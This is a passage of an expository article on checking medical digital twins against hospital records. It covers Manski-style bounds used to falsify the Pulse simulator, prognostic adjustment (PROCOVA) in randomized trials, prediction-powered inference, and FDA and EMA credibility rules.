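Randomized treatment would rule out World B. If a coin toss had decided who received the treatment, the 300 untreated patients would differ from the 700 treated ones only by chance, and about 60 percent of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment. For a sequence of treatments, each step needs its own random choice. This is one reason companies that use twins in drug development still run randomized trials, some of which include the twins in their design.

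If treatments were not randomized, an analyst can assume there was no unmeasured confounding at any step and compare patients with the same recorded history who received different treatments. This assumption holds if the recorded history and the treatment determine the next reading exactly, because no hidden factor can then affect the outcome. That may be true of some machines, but patients with identical records often respond differently to the same dose. Cornish and colleagues expect the assumption to fail in most such datasets.

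Experiments have limits too, because they only cover the treatments that someone tried. In *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) construct examples of systems with feedback that give the same results in every experiment of a finite set but different answers to the question of interest. They conclude that validation always needs some assumptions about how the system works. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proposes choosing experiments to separate models that fit the existing data equally well but predict different effects from interventions. Its guarantee covers a limited range of interventions and requires that one of the candidate models be true, which is hard to be sure of when modeling the human body.

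### Worst-case bounds from the records

Cornish and colleagues can't certify that a twin is correct, so they try to falsify it, an approach they take from the philosopher Karl Popper. They look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct, then check whether the records contradict any of them, since one contradiction is enough to show that the twin is wrong.

The statements come from bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let $p$ be the share of patients who received the treatment and $s$ the share of those who survived. Let $r$ be the share of the untreated patients who would have survived with treatment. If the hospital had treated everyone, survival would have been

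$$p\,s + (1-p)\,r$$

The records give $p$ and $s$. They give no information about $r$, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so survival must lie between

$$p\,s \quad\text{and}\quad p\,s + (1-p)$$

In the example, the hospital treated 70 percent of patients, and 60 percent of those survived. The lower bound is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, as in World B. The upper bound adds the 30 percent who were untreated, for a total of 72 percent, as in a third world where treatment would have saved all 300 of them.

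A twin that predicts 80 percent survival is therefore wrong, regardless of why the doctors treated some patients and not others. Twins that predict 45, 60 or 70 percent all pass, although at most one can be right. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the width of the bounds always equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, here 30 percent. More records of the same kind would make the estimates of the bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds closer together.

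The bounds are much less informative about whether a treatment works. If the hospital had treated nobody, survival would have been between 15 and 85 percent, so the effect of treatment could be anything from a 43-point drop in survival to a 57-point gain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) considers such bounds of little practical interest because they often include zero. They always include zero when there are two options and a yes-or-no outcome. But a twin predicts a specific survival rate for each option, and the records can contradict that prediction even when they can't show whether treatment helps or harms.

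### Treatments given hour by hour

When treatment changes every hour, only patients who received the whole sequence count as having followed it. If 70 percent of patients received the specified treatment each hour, independently of the hour before, only 24 percent would have followed a four-hour sequence. The bounds on survival would then be 76 percentage points wide.

The most common choice in the sepsis records was to give neither fluids nor vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which accounts for 36 percent of patient-hours. If treatment each hour were independent of the other hours, fewer than 2 percent of patients would have gone four hours without either. Real treatment changes less from hour to hour, but most of the 390,625 possible four-hour sequences must still be very rare or absent among fewer than 12,000 patients.

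A sequence that is rare overall can be common within a group. For example, if doctors gave 95 percent of patients with persistently low blood pressure the same high dose each hour, about 81 percent of that group would receive the full four-hour sequence, and the bounds would be only 19 points wide.

Manski's bounds allow patients to be grouped by what was known before the first treatment, but not by later readings. A patient who departs from the treatment sequence after one hour has no second-hour reading under that sequence, so nobody can say whether their blood pressure would have stayed low.

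Cornish and colleagues solve this by following each patient only as far as the treatment matched:

1. Count the steps, $N$, before the patient's treatment first departs from the sequence.
2. Keep the patient if the readings up to step $N$ fit the description of the group, and ignore later readings.
3. If the patient followed the whole sequence, use the actual outcome.
4. If the patient departed from it, use the lowest possible outcome for the lower bound and the highest possible outcome for the upper bound.
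5. Average over the patients kept.

The second step keeps everyone who belongs in the group. It may also keep some who don't, because their blood pressure would have risen later if they had stayed on the sequence. But these extra patients all departed from the sequence, so each contributes a worst-case value, which can widen the bounds but can't make them wrong.

If the outcome lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ and the resulting bounds are $Q_{\text{lo}}$ and $Q_{\text{up}}$, then

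$$\frac{Q_{\text{up}} - Q_{\text{lo}}}{y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}}} = 1 - (\text{share of the kept patients who followed the whole sequence})$$

The bounds widen toward the full range of possible outcomes as the sequence becomes rarer within the group. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions, because each bound equals the true average in some possible world that fits the records. They also prove that, in general, the groups have to cover ranges of readings, because the records alone give no useful bound for an exact value of a continuous measurement.

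### Pulse and 11,677 patients

The records came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Cornish and colleagues selected 11,677 patients with sepsis and used hourly readings from their first four hours in intensive care. Each hour's treatment combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

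Survival has natural limits of 0 and 1, but blood sodium does not, so the researchers set limits for each comparison at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the readings in a small sample of similar patients. They then moved any value outside the limits to the nearest limit, both in the records and in Pulse's output. Suppose the limits for sodium are 134 and 142 units, 60 percent of the group followed the sequence, and their average was 137. The bounds are

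$$0.6 \times 137 + 0.4 \times 134 = 135.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 137 + 0.4 \times 142 = 139.0$$

If Pulse's average for the same group and sequence is 141, its prediction is too high even if the doctors had hidden reasons for every decision.

The researchers used 583 of the patients only to decide what to test. They grouped patients by sex, by age, and by whether the quantity being tested was above or below its median at each hour. Every combination of group and treatment sequence that occurred in at least one of the 583 patients became a test case, which gave 721 cases across 14 quantities. Each case has two hypotheses, that Pulse's average is not below the lower bound and that it is not above the upper bound, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. The researchers tested these on data from the other 11,094 patients and from 26,115 simulated ones.

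With this many tests, some would fail by chance, so the researchers limited the probability of even one false failure to 5 percent. For a group of $n$ patients, their method allows a margin of error of

$$(y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false failure in a single test. For the first failure to count, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.05/1,442, or 0.000035. The margin is then 7 percent of the range for 1,000 patients and 23 percent for 100, and Pulse's own average has a similar margin. A small group can therefore reveal only very large errors.

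Even so, 85 of the hypotheses failed.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium in the blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
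| Five others, including heart rate | 576 | 0 |

The paper reports that ten quantities failed, but its tables list the nine above. The tenth may be oxygen pressure, which failed once when the researchers repeated the analysis with Manski's original bounds. Those bounds produced only 22 failures among 690 hypotheses, so grouping patients by their later readings made the test considerably more powerful. Calculating the margins with a less strict method that relies on approximations raised the number of failures from 85 to 281.

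Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and consistently too high for sodium and glucose. The developers therefore have specific errors to correct, and users know which outputs to distrust.

Many of the failures may have occurred because the virtual patients began with the wrong blood chemistry, rather than because of the way Pulse simulates treatment. The version in the study let users set a patient's starting age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressures, and gave everything else a default value. Of the 85 failures, 83 were in quantities that started from a default. The other two were among 560 hypotheses about quantities that users could set. Pulse is still incorrect by the paper's definition, but letting users enter blood test results might fix the problem without rewriting the equations. The simulated patients also took in nutrients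 and water in the third hour, which could have contributed to the high glucose.

### A closer match that failed

Comparing a twin's output directly with the records of patients who received the same treatment can mislead, as Cornish and colleagues show with two cases for bicarbonate. In the first, Pulse's averages were some distance from the recorded ones but stayed within the bounds for all four hours. In the second, the averages were closer to the records, so a direct comparison would have favored this case, even though Pulse is known to be wrong there because its average in the first hour was above the upper bound.

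This can happen because the bounds depend on how many patients followed the sequence as well as their average outcome. In the next table's invented example, bicarbonate can range from 20 to 28 units.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average of those who followed the sequence | 24 | 24 |
| Twin's average | 26 | 25 |
| Share who followed the sequence | 30% | 90% |
| Bounds | 21.2 to 26.8 | 23.6 to 24.4 |
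| Result | Passes | Fails |

In Group 1, the twin misses the recorded average by two units, but 70 percent of the group received something else and could have responded quite differently. In Group 2, the twin misses by one unit, and the remaining 10 percent of patients are too few to account for the difference. The researchers found similar cases for glucose. Two pairs of graphs looked almost the same, with Pulse's values close to the recorded ones in both, but only one of the predictions passed.

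A direct comparison can also reject a correct twin. In another example from the paper, drivers with worn brake pads avoid braking hard because the car would skid, and the records don't include the age of the pads. All the recorded hard braking therefore comes from cars with new pads, which stop well. Against these records, a twin that correctly predicts some skids looks less accurate than one that leaves out worn pads.

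### What a pass leaves open

A twin that passes every test may still be badly wrong. A learned simulator that reproduces the records perfectly will always pass, however confounded the records are. This is because the bounds come from mixing the recorded average of the patients who followed a sequence with values at either extreme, so that average always lies between them.

One example is the hospital that gave a life-saving drug mostly to its sickest patients. A simulator fitted to its records without severity of illness wrongly predicts that 33 percent of patients would die if everyone received the drug, and 18 percent if no one did. The hospital treated half its patients, so the bounds on the death rate are 16.5 to 66.5 percent with the drug and 9 to 59 percent without it. Both wrong predictions fall well within these bounds, so the test doesn't catch them. The method is more useful for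 mechanistic simulators such as Pulse, whose predictions can disagree with the records.

Slow outcomes make the bounds even wider. If 95 percent of heart patients took each of inclisiran's roughly eleven injections, regardless of whether they had taken the others, 57 percent would complete the five-year schedule. If 6 percent of those patients had a heart attack or stroke, the bounds on the rate for everyone would run from about 3 to 46 percent. A good cholesterol drug changes the five-year rate by only a few percentage points, so a simulator could be wrong about the entire benefit and still pass. The Pulse study avoided this problem by testing readings over four hours, but those tests can't show whether Pulse would correctly predict who leaves hospital alive.

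Cornish and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the future will resemble the records. The MIMIC-III patients entered intensive care between 2001 and 2012. If sepsis patients now respond differently, perhaps because they arrive earlier or have different infections, a failure in the old records might no longer matter, and a pass might be even weaker evidence than it was then. The choice of groups was also somewhat arbitrary. The study covered only treatment sequences that occurred in its sample of 583 patients, although a policy trained in Pulse could choose sequences that did not.

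### Limiting the strength of the hidden factor

The worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that every untreated patient would have died with treatment, which is often absurd. Assuming no unmeasured confounding is the opposite extreme. *Coping with Inductive Risk* describes the choice between them using Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", the principle that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds.

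Some assumptions come from medical knowledge. If the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it, the 150 untreated survivors in the example would also have survived with treatment, which raises the lower bound from 42 to 57 percent. This assumption rules out World B, and its reliability depends on the evidence that the treatment is harmless.

Another assumption is that different doctors' patients would respond equally well to the treatment. In an example from *Coping with Inductive Risk*, three doctors' records put survival between 40 and 70 percent, 20 and 60 percent, and 50 and 100 percent. Under this assumption, the true figure must fall within all three ranges, so it lies between 50 and 60 percent. The assumption fails if the sickest patients go to the most experienced doctor.

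Sensitivity analysis instead limits how strongly a hidden factor can influence treatment. In a version that Tan introduced in 2006, the analyst chooses a number $\Lambda$ and assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds of treatment, given the records and the hidden factor}}{\text{odds of treatment, given the records alone}} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

In the example, doctors treated 70 percent of patients, or odds of 7 to 3. With $\Lambda$ at 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve those odds, so doctors who knew about it would treat between 54 and 82 percent of any kind of patient.

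This also limits how different the untreated patients can be. Among treated patients, 60 percent survived and 40 percent died. If the untreated patients had been treated, each of these shares could have been between half and twice as large. At least 30 percent of them would therefore have survived and at least 20 percent would have died, which puts their survival rate between 30 and 80 percent. Combining this range with the treated patients' survival rate gives an overall rate of 51 to 66 percent if everyone had been treated.

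| Largest effect of the hidden factor on the odds | Survival if the hospital had treated everyone |
|---|---|
| None ($\Lambda = 1$) | 60% |
| 1.5 times | 54 to 64% |
| 2 times | 51 to 66% |
| 5 times | 46 to 70% |
| No limit | 42 to 72% |

A twin that predicts 68 percent survival passes the worst-case test but fails when $\Lambda$ is 2. It first passes when $\Lambda$ reaches 3, so it can be right only if something outside the records changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at least three for some patients. A doctor may be able to judge whether that is likely. But the records can't confirm any particular limit, as Taufiq (2024) warns in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, and a twin that fails only under such a limit may still be correct.

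When treatments are given in sequence, the hidden factor can influence every decision, so even a modest limit on its influence at each step can allow a large effect overall. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) extends Tan's approach to treatments given over time and derives the narrowest possible bounds, which it describes as technically difficult to calculate from real data.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume a limit on how long a hidden factor acts rather than on how strong it is. At each visit, something unrecorded, such as a brief flare of symptoms, may affect both the treatment and the patient's next state, but it has no further direct effect. The analyst can calculate bounds for each step separately and combine them, working backwards from the last step. This makes better use of the records, because a patient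 whose treatment departed from the sequence in the first hour can still provide information about the third. The analyst can also use the calculation to choose treatments by their worst-case result, much as pessimistic algorithms do, but with the uncertainty calculated from the records rather than from disagreement between networks.

Both approaches still require a judgment about the missing information. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) therefore proposes that developers first fix the assumptions and the allowed discrepancy, then check whether the twin's estimate is compatible with the range real data permit. Under its rules, a language model may comment on whether a prediction is medically plausible, but its opinion can't override a valid contradiction.

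Alvarez and Ferrando assume that hidden factors are brief, and exclude lasting ones such as chronic frailty or poverty. This suits some hospital decisions, but the excluded factors are the ones most likely to matter over five years of heart disease. A frail patient may stop taking a drug in the first year and have a heart attack in the fourth. If the records omit frailty, a simulator could wrongly attribute the heart attack to stopping the drug.

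## Trial designs and rules that allow for a wrong simulator

Hospital records can't show that a simulator is right, but some trial designs work even when it is wrong. They combine its predictions with real outcomes so that its errors make the answer less precise instead of wrong. Regulators instead ask for more evidence about a simulator the more a decision depends on it.

### A forecast for each patient

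Unlearn, a company in San Francisco, uses forecasts of individual patients to make randomized trials smaller. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, set out its method, which the company calls PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment:

1. Train a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care, so that it predicts a patient's outcome from measurements taken at the start.
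2. Use it to forecast how each participant in the new trial would do without the new drug. Unlearn calls this forecast the participant's digital twin, though it uses only data from before treatment.
3. Assign the participants to the drug or a placebo at random, as usual, and wait for their outcomes.
4. Compare the two groups, adjusting for any difference between their forecasts.

Suppose that over 18 months, patients on placebo get worse by 6.0 points on a test of memory and thinking, and patients on the drug by 4.6. The raw difference is 1.4 points in the drug's favor. But the twins predicted a decline of 5.5 points for the placebo group and 5.1 for the drug group, so the drug group happened to include slightly milder cases. The analysis corrects for this with

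$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_{\text{drug}} - \bar Y_{\text{placebo}}) - b\,(\bar M_{\text{drug}} - \bar M_{\text{placebo}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is a group's average decline and $\bar M$ its average forecast. The slope $b$, which the analysis estimates from the trial's own data, is how much the real decline changes when the forecast changes by one point. If $b$ is 0.8, the imbalance accounts for 0.32 of the 1.4 points, and the estimated benefit is about 1.1.

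If every forecast is 3 points too high, the two averages become 8.5 and 8.1. They still differ by 0.4, so the estimate stays the same. If the forecasts are pure noise, $b$ comes out close to zero and the correction nearly vanishes. The forecasts use only information from before treatment, and the trial assigns the drug at random, so the groups' average forecasts differ only by chance. That difference averages zero over many repetitions of the trial, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it does not bias the result. Estimating $b$ can introduce a small bias, but it shrinks as the trial grows.

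A bad twin does cost precision. If $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by

$$1 - \rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so 750 patients give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without adjustment. A correlation of zero allows no reduction. Schuler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a good model explains 10 to 30 percent of the variance in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.32 and 0.55. Halving the number of patients would require a correlation of 0.71.

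The simple formula assumes two groups of equal size in which outcomes vary equally and the forecasts work equally well. Unlearn trains its models on untreated patients, so the forecasts may fit worse in the drug group. With correlations of 0.5 on placebo and 0.3 on the drug, the saving drops from 25 to 16 percent. In a trial with groups of unequal size, an adjustment that uses the same slope for both groups can increase the variance. Schuler and colleagues avoid this by letting the slope differ between the groups.

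The reduction in patient numbers also looks larger than it is, because the formula compares PROCOVA with no adjustment. In data from 6,919 people with early Alzheimer's disease, the twin's forecasts had a correlation of 0.44 with the later decline, enough for a trial to need 19 percent fewer patients. But the score on one part of the cognitive test that patients take at the start had a correlation of 0.39, and adjusting for that score alone would reduce the number by 15 percent. The twin would reduce the remaining number by only about 5 percent. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) reports that when outcomes depend linearly on the starting measurements, a twin gives no benefit over ordinary adjustment.

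### The European opinion

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of mid-stage and late-stage trials in September 2022. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) agrees that a poor model neither biases the estimate nor makes a false success more likely, given a large enough trial. It sets several conditions:

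- The outcome has to be a continuous measurement, such as a memory score, and not an event such as a heart attack.
- The company has to fix the forecasting model in advance, without using any data from the trial.
- It should estimate the correlation on patients whose data did not train the model, and allow for that estimate being too high.
- The trial has to remain large enough for its other purposes, such as finding side effects.

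The allowance is a factor that multiplies the expected correlation. Unlearn suggested a factor near 1 for a model that has passed extensive tests on outside data, and about 0.5 for one that its developers built and tested on the same data. If the expected correlation is 0.5, a factor of 0.9 reduces the saving from 25 to 20 percent, and a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 6 percent.

Without such an allowance, a bad twin can still lead a company to enroll too few patients. Suppose an ordinary trial would need 1,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, and the company enrolls 750 because it expects a correlation of 0.5 between the twins' predictions and patients' actual outcomes. If the correlation is actually 0.3, the chance of detecting the benefit falls to 72 percent, and if it is zero, to 68 percent. The company may then abandon a good drug, although a useless drug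 is no more likely to pass.

The EMA declined to endorse any procedure for building the model. It warned that old records may predict badly if standard care has since changed. It also objected that Unlearn's demonstration left out patients who had dropped out of the trial, which regulators would not accept in a real application. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on adjustment leaves room for such scores if the company finalizes them before anyone knows who received the drug.

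Savings on later data have been modest. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025), by a team from AbbVie and Unlearn, reanalyzed a completed Alzheimer's trial with 453 patients. The twins' forecasts had correlations of 0.36 and 0.31 with the two main measures of decline after 96 weeks. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the variance by about 11 percent, and the team estimated that a similar trial could enroll 5 to 10 percent fewer patients. *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups* (Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues, 2025) estimated the savings for a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab, but used synthetic data instead of the real patients' data.

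Heart trials would probably gain less. Suppose half the patients have a 5 percent risk of a heart attack during the trial, half have a 25 percent risk, and the twins predict every patient's risk exactly. The outcomes still depend mostly on chance, so the correlation is only 0.28 and the saving is 8 percent. Adjusting for a patient's risk also changes what the hazard ratio measures, even in a randomized trial. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) proposes a version of PROCOVA that keeps the ordinary hazard ratio. A company might finish recruiting sooner, but no version of PROCOVA would shorten the five-year follow-up.

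### Twins in place of a control group

A company could save many more patients by giving everyone the drug and comparing them with their own twins. *Causal inference and digital twins* discusses designs in which twins supplement a control group or replace part of it, and mentions PROCOVA as a related step towards acceptance. The statistics are very different, though. In PROCOVA, an error that affects all the forecasts appears in both groups and cancels. If twins are the whole control group, nothing cancels it:

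$$\text{expected result} = \text{true benefit} + \text{average error of the twins}$$

Here the benefit is the decline that the drug prevents, and the error is how much the twins overstate the decline without the drug. Suppose a drug does nothing and patients decline by 5 points, but the twins predict 6 because the patients in the old records got worse faster. The drug will then seem to prevent 1 point of decline. If individual declines have a standard deviation of 8 points, close to the figure in Schuler and colleagues' data, the estimated benefit in a trial of 400 treated patients has a standard error of 0.4 points. The useless drug will look significantly beneficial about 70 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent in a proper randomized trial. With 1,600 patients, a false success is almost certain, because a larger trial measures the twins' error more precisely.

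Milder ways of borrowing from old records have this problem to a lesser degree. Some methods reweight past patients to resemble those in the trial, and others give past patients less weight when their results differ from the trial's. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients*, a reanalysis of a trial in a rare inherited movement disorder, notes that unmeasured confounding can still bias such methods. According to *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials*, they also usually fail to control the rate of false successes.

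A comparison with past patients can still be convincing when the effect is very large. If nearly everyone with a disease dies within a year and most treated patients survive, an error of 5 percentage points in the twins' predictions hardly matters. American regulations have long accepted historical controls in special cases like this. A cholesterol drug is much less suited to such a comparison because its effect on five-year risk is so small.

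### Many simulated outcomes, corrected by a few real ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general way to use predictions that may be wrong. An analyst averages many predicted outcomes, measures the predictor's average error on a small number of real ones, and subtracts that error from the average.

Suppose a laboratory runs a robot policy in a video simulator from 10,000 starting scenes, and 80 percent of the runs succeed. It picks another 100 scenes at random and runs the policy on each of them, once in the simulator and once on the real robot. The policy succeeds in 78 of the simulated runs and 63 of the real ones. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by about 15 points, and the corrected estimate is 65 percent.

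*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula in a form that lets the analyst decide how much weight the simulator should have:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Z_i - \lambda g_i\right)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ scenes with only a simulated result $g_j$, and the second covers the $n$ scenes with both a real result $Z_i$ and a simulated one $g_i$. The simulated results enter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if both sets of scenes come from the same source, the simulator's bias cancels for any weight $\lambda$ that the analyst fixes beforehand.

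How much this helps depends on how often the simulator is right about individual scenes. Suppose it showed success in 17 attempts that really failed and failure in 2 that really succeeded.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 80% | 0.4 points |
| 100 real attempts only ($\lambda = 0$) | 63% | 4.8 points |
| Corrected simulator, full weight ($\lambda = 1$) | 65% | 4.1 points |
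| Corrected simulator, best weight ($\lambda = 0.68$) | 64% | 3.9 points |

The simulator alone gives by far the smallest standard error and the worst estimate. At the best weight, combining the simulated results with the 100 real attempts gives the same precision as about 153 real attempts alone. The variance factor is again close to $1-\rho^2$, where the correlation between simulated and real results is now 0.59. Another million simulated runs would barely improve the precision, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 real attempts. A simulator with the right average, but whose results were unrelated to how hard each scene was, would not reduce the number of real attempts needed. At a correlation of 0.20, the figure for the digital twins of American survey respondents, that number would fall by 4 percent.

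The method requires no assumptions about the simulator, but the real cases must be a random sample of the situations the estimate is about, with the same policy and the same definition of success. If the laboratory tries the real robot only on tidy tables, where the simulator overestimates success by 5 points instead of 15, the corrected estimate will be 75 percent, 10 points higher than with a random sample. When the policy changes, the old correction is no longer valid and the laboratory needs new real attempts, because a policy trained in the simulator may exploit the simulator's errors.

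The ataxia reanalysis compared PROCOVA with a version of prediction-powered inference for trials and with a third method based on forecasts. All three narrowed the confidence intervals and led to the same conclusion, that the trial had not shown a significant effect. According to the reanalysis, choosing the weight $\lambda$ from the trial's own data can introduce bias unless the analyst sets each patient's weight using other patients' data.

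For a heart drug, the few real cases would have to be patients who had already taken that drug for five years. Researchers could use patients from a finished trial of evolocumab to estimate a simulator's average error for that drug, and perhaps for other drugs that target PCSK9, but not for a drug with an unexpected harm, such as torcetrapib.

### V&V 40 and the decision at stake

Regulators often have to judge a simulator for which no such correction is available. The best-known procedure is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, which covers physics-based models of medical devices. It calls for both validation and verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly.

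Under V&V 40, a developer first writes down the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The model risk then depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how badly a wrong decision could turn out. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that the required credibility rises with this risk. The same model can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

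Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, worked through an example with two uses of a model that predicts how a titanium plate for repairing broken ribs bends under load. They rated the model's influence as high when it was the only evidence on whether adding screw holes would weaken the plate, and as medium when it supported physical tests of plates with new shapes. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium in both uses, because a broken plate could mean another operation.

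The model matched bending tests to within 5 percent and predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2 percent. Park and Lee acknowledge that nobody tested the plates with extra holes, so the riskier use relied on extrapolation, although extrapolating to a small change in a metal plate is fairly safe. They also validated the model under only one loading condition, which is the lowest grade for that item on the standard's scale.

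Developers have a lot of freedom in these ratings. At a 2024 webinar, Brent Craven of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that V&V 40 gives no numerical measure of a model's final credibility and that the justification is sometimes subjective. The procedure requires developers to state what depends on the model, which makes a weak argument easier to spot, but it can't make up for a missing comparison with reality.

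### American rules for devices and drugs

The FDA based its November 2023 device guidance on V&V 40 but included more kinds of validation, such as comparison with clinical data. According to FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, the guidance applies to physics-based and mechanistic models but not to standalone machine learning. It would cover a simulator like Pulse as part of a device application, but not a neural network trained to predict glucose from patients' records.

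Developers can still submit hybrid models despite this exclusion. In the webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), Pras Pathmanathan of the FDA advised them to separate the parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physics and the agency's other resources to the machine learning, and talk to reviewers early. The parts are hard to separate when the network corrects the equations at every step, because the errors of each part depend on the other.

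FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) covers machine learning, along with mechanistic models and models of how response varies with dose. Published in June, it is the American version of an international guideline that the EMA adopted in January. It uses the ratings from V&V 40 and adds one for how far the proposed use departs from what regulators normally expect. When a model is the only support for a decision, M15 generally rates its influence as high.

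M15 recommends that companies write down their analysis plan and criteria before they see the data. Such a plan would have settled some of the doubts about the forecast of VESALIUS-CV that appeared after the trial's results. Under M15, testing on independent data is generally only "encouraged", but it is essential for some uses. M15, like other FDA guidance, is not binding.

A simulated trial such as SIRIUS could receive very different ratings depending on its use. If a company used it to choose how many patients to enroll in a real trial, a wrong forecast would waste money or leave that trial too small, but the trial would still measure the drug's actual effect. If the company offered the forecast as its only proof that the drug prevents heart attacks, the model's influence and the consequence of an error would presumably both be high.

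None of these documents contains a list of approved uses, but together with past decisions they show where regulators accept simulated evidence.

| Use of the simulator | Position of regulators | Real evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the analysis of a randomized trial | EMA accepts PROCOVA for continuous outcomes | The trial itself, with a real control group |
| Predicting stress in an implant | The FDA calls this a well-established use | Tests that validate the model |
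| Replacing animal tests of insulin controllers | The FDA agreed to this in 2008 | Human trials |
| Helping to choose a drug's dose | M15 covers it, with scrutiny in proportion to the risk | Data to build and check the model, then trials |
| Serving as the only evidence for a high-risk device | Possible in theory, according to FDA staff | Depends on the case |
| Proving that a drug works | Supporting role at most | At least one well-controlled trial |

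Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at the FDA, told the webinar that getting a high-risk device approved from simulation alone would be "a hard road to travel". He suggested that combining real and simulated patients in one analysis would be easier. But this has the same problem as twin control groups, because the simulator's errors affect the result in proportion to the weight given to the simulated patients.

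In the same month as M15, the FDA revised its draft guidance on proof of drug effectiveness. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the draft clarifies when a company can rely on one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. A simulation might conceivably contribute to that confirmatory evidence. Under this standard, a company that claims its drug prevents heart attacks still needs a trial that counts them, unless regulators accept a marker instead, as they did when they approved inclisiran for lowering cholesterol.
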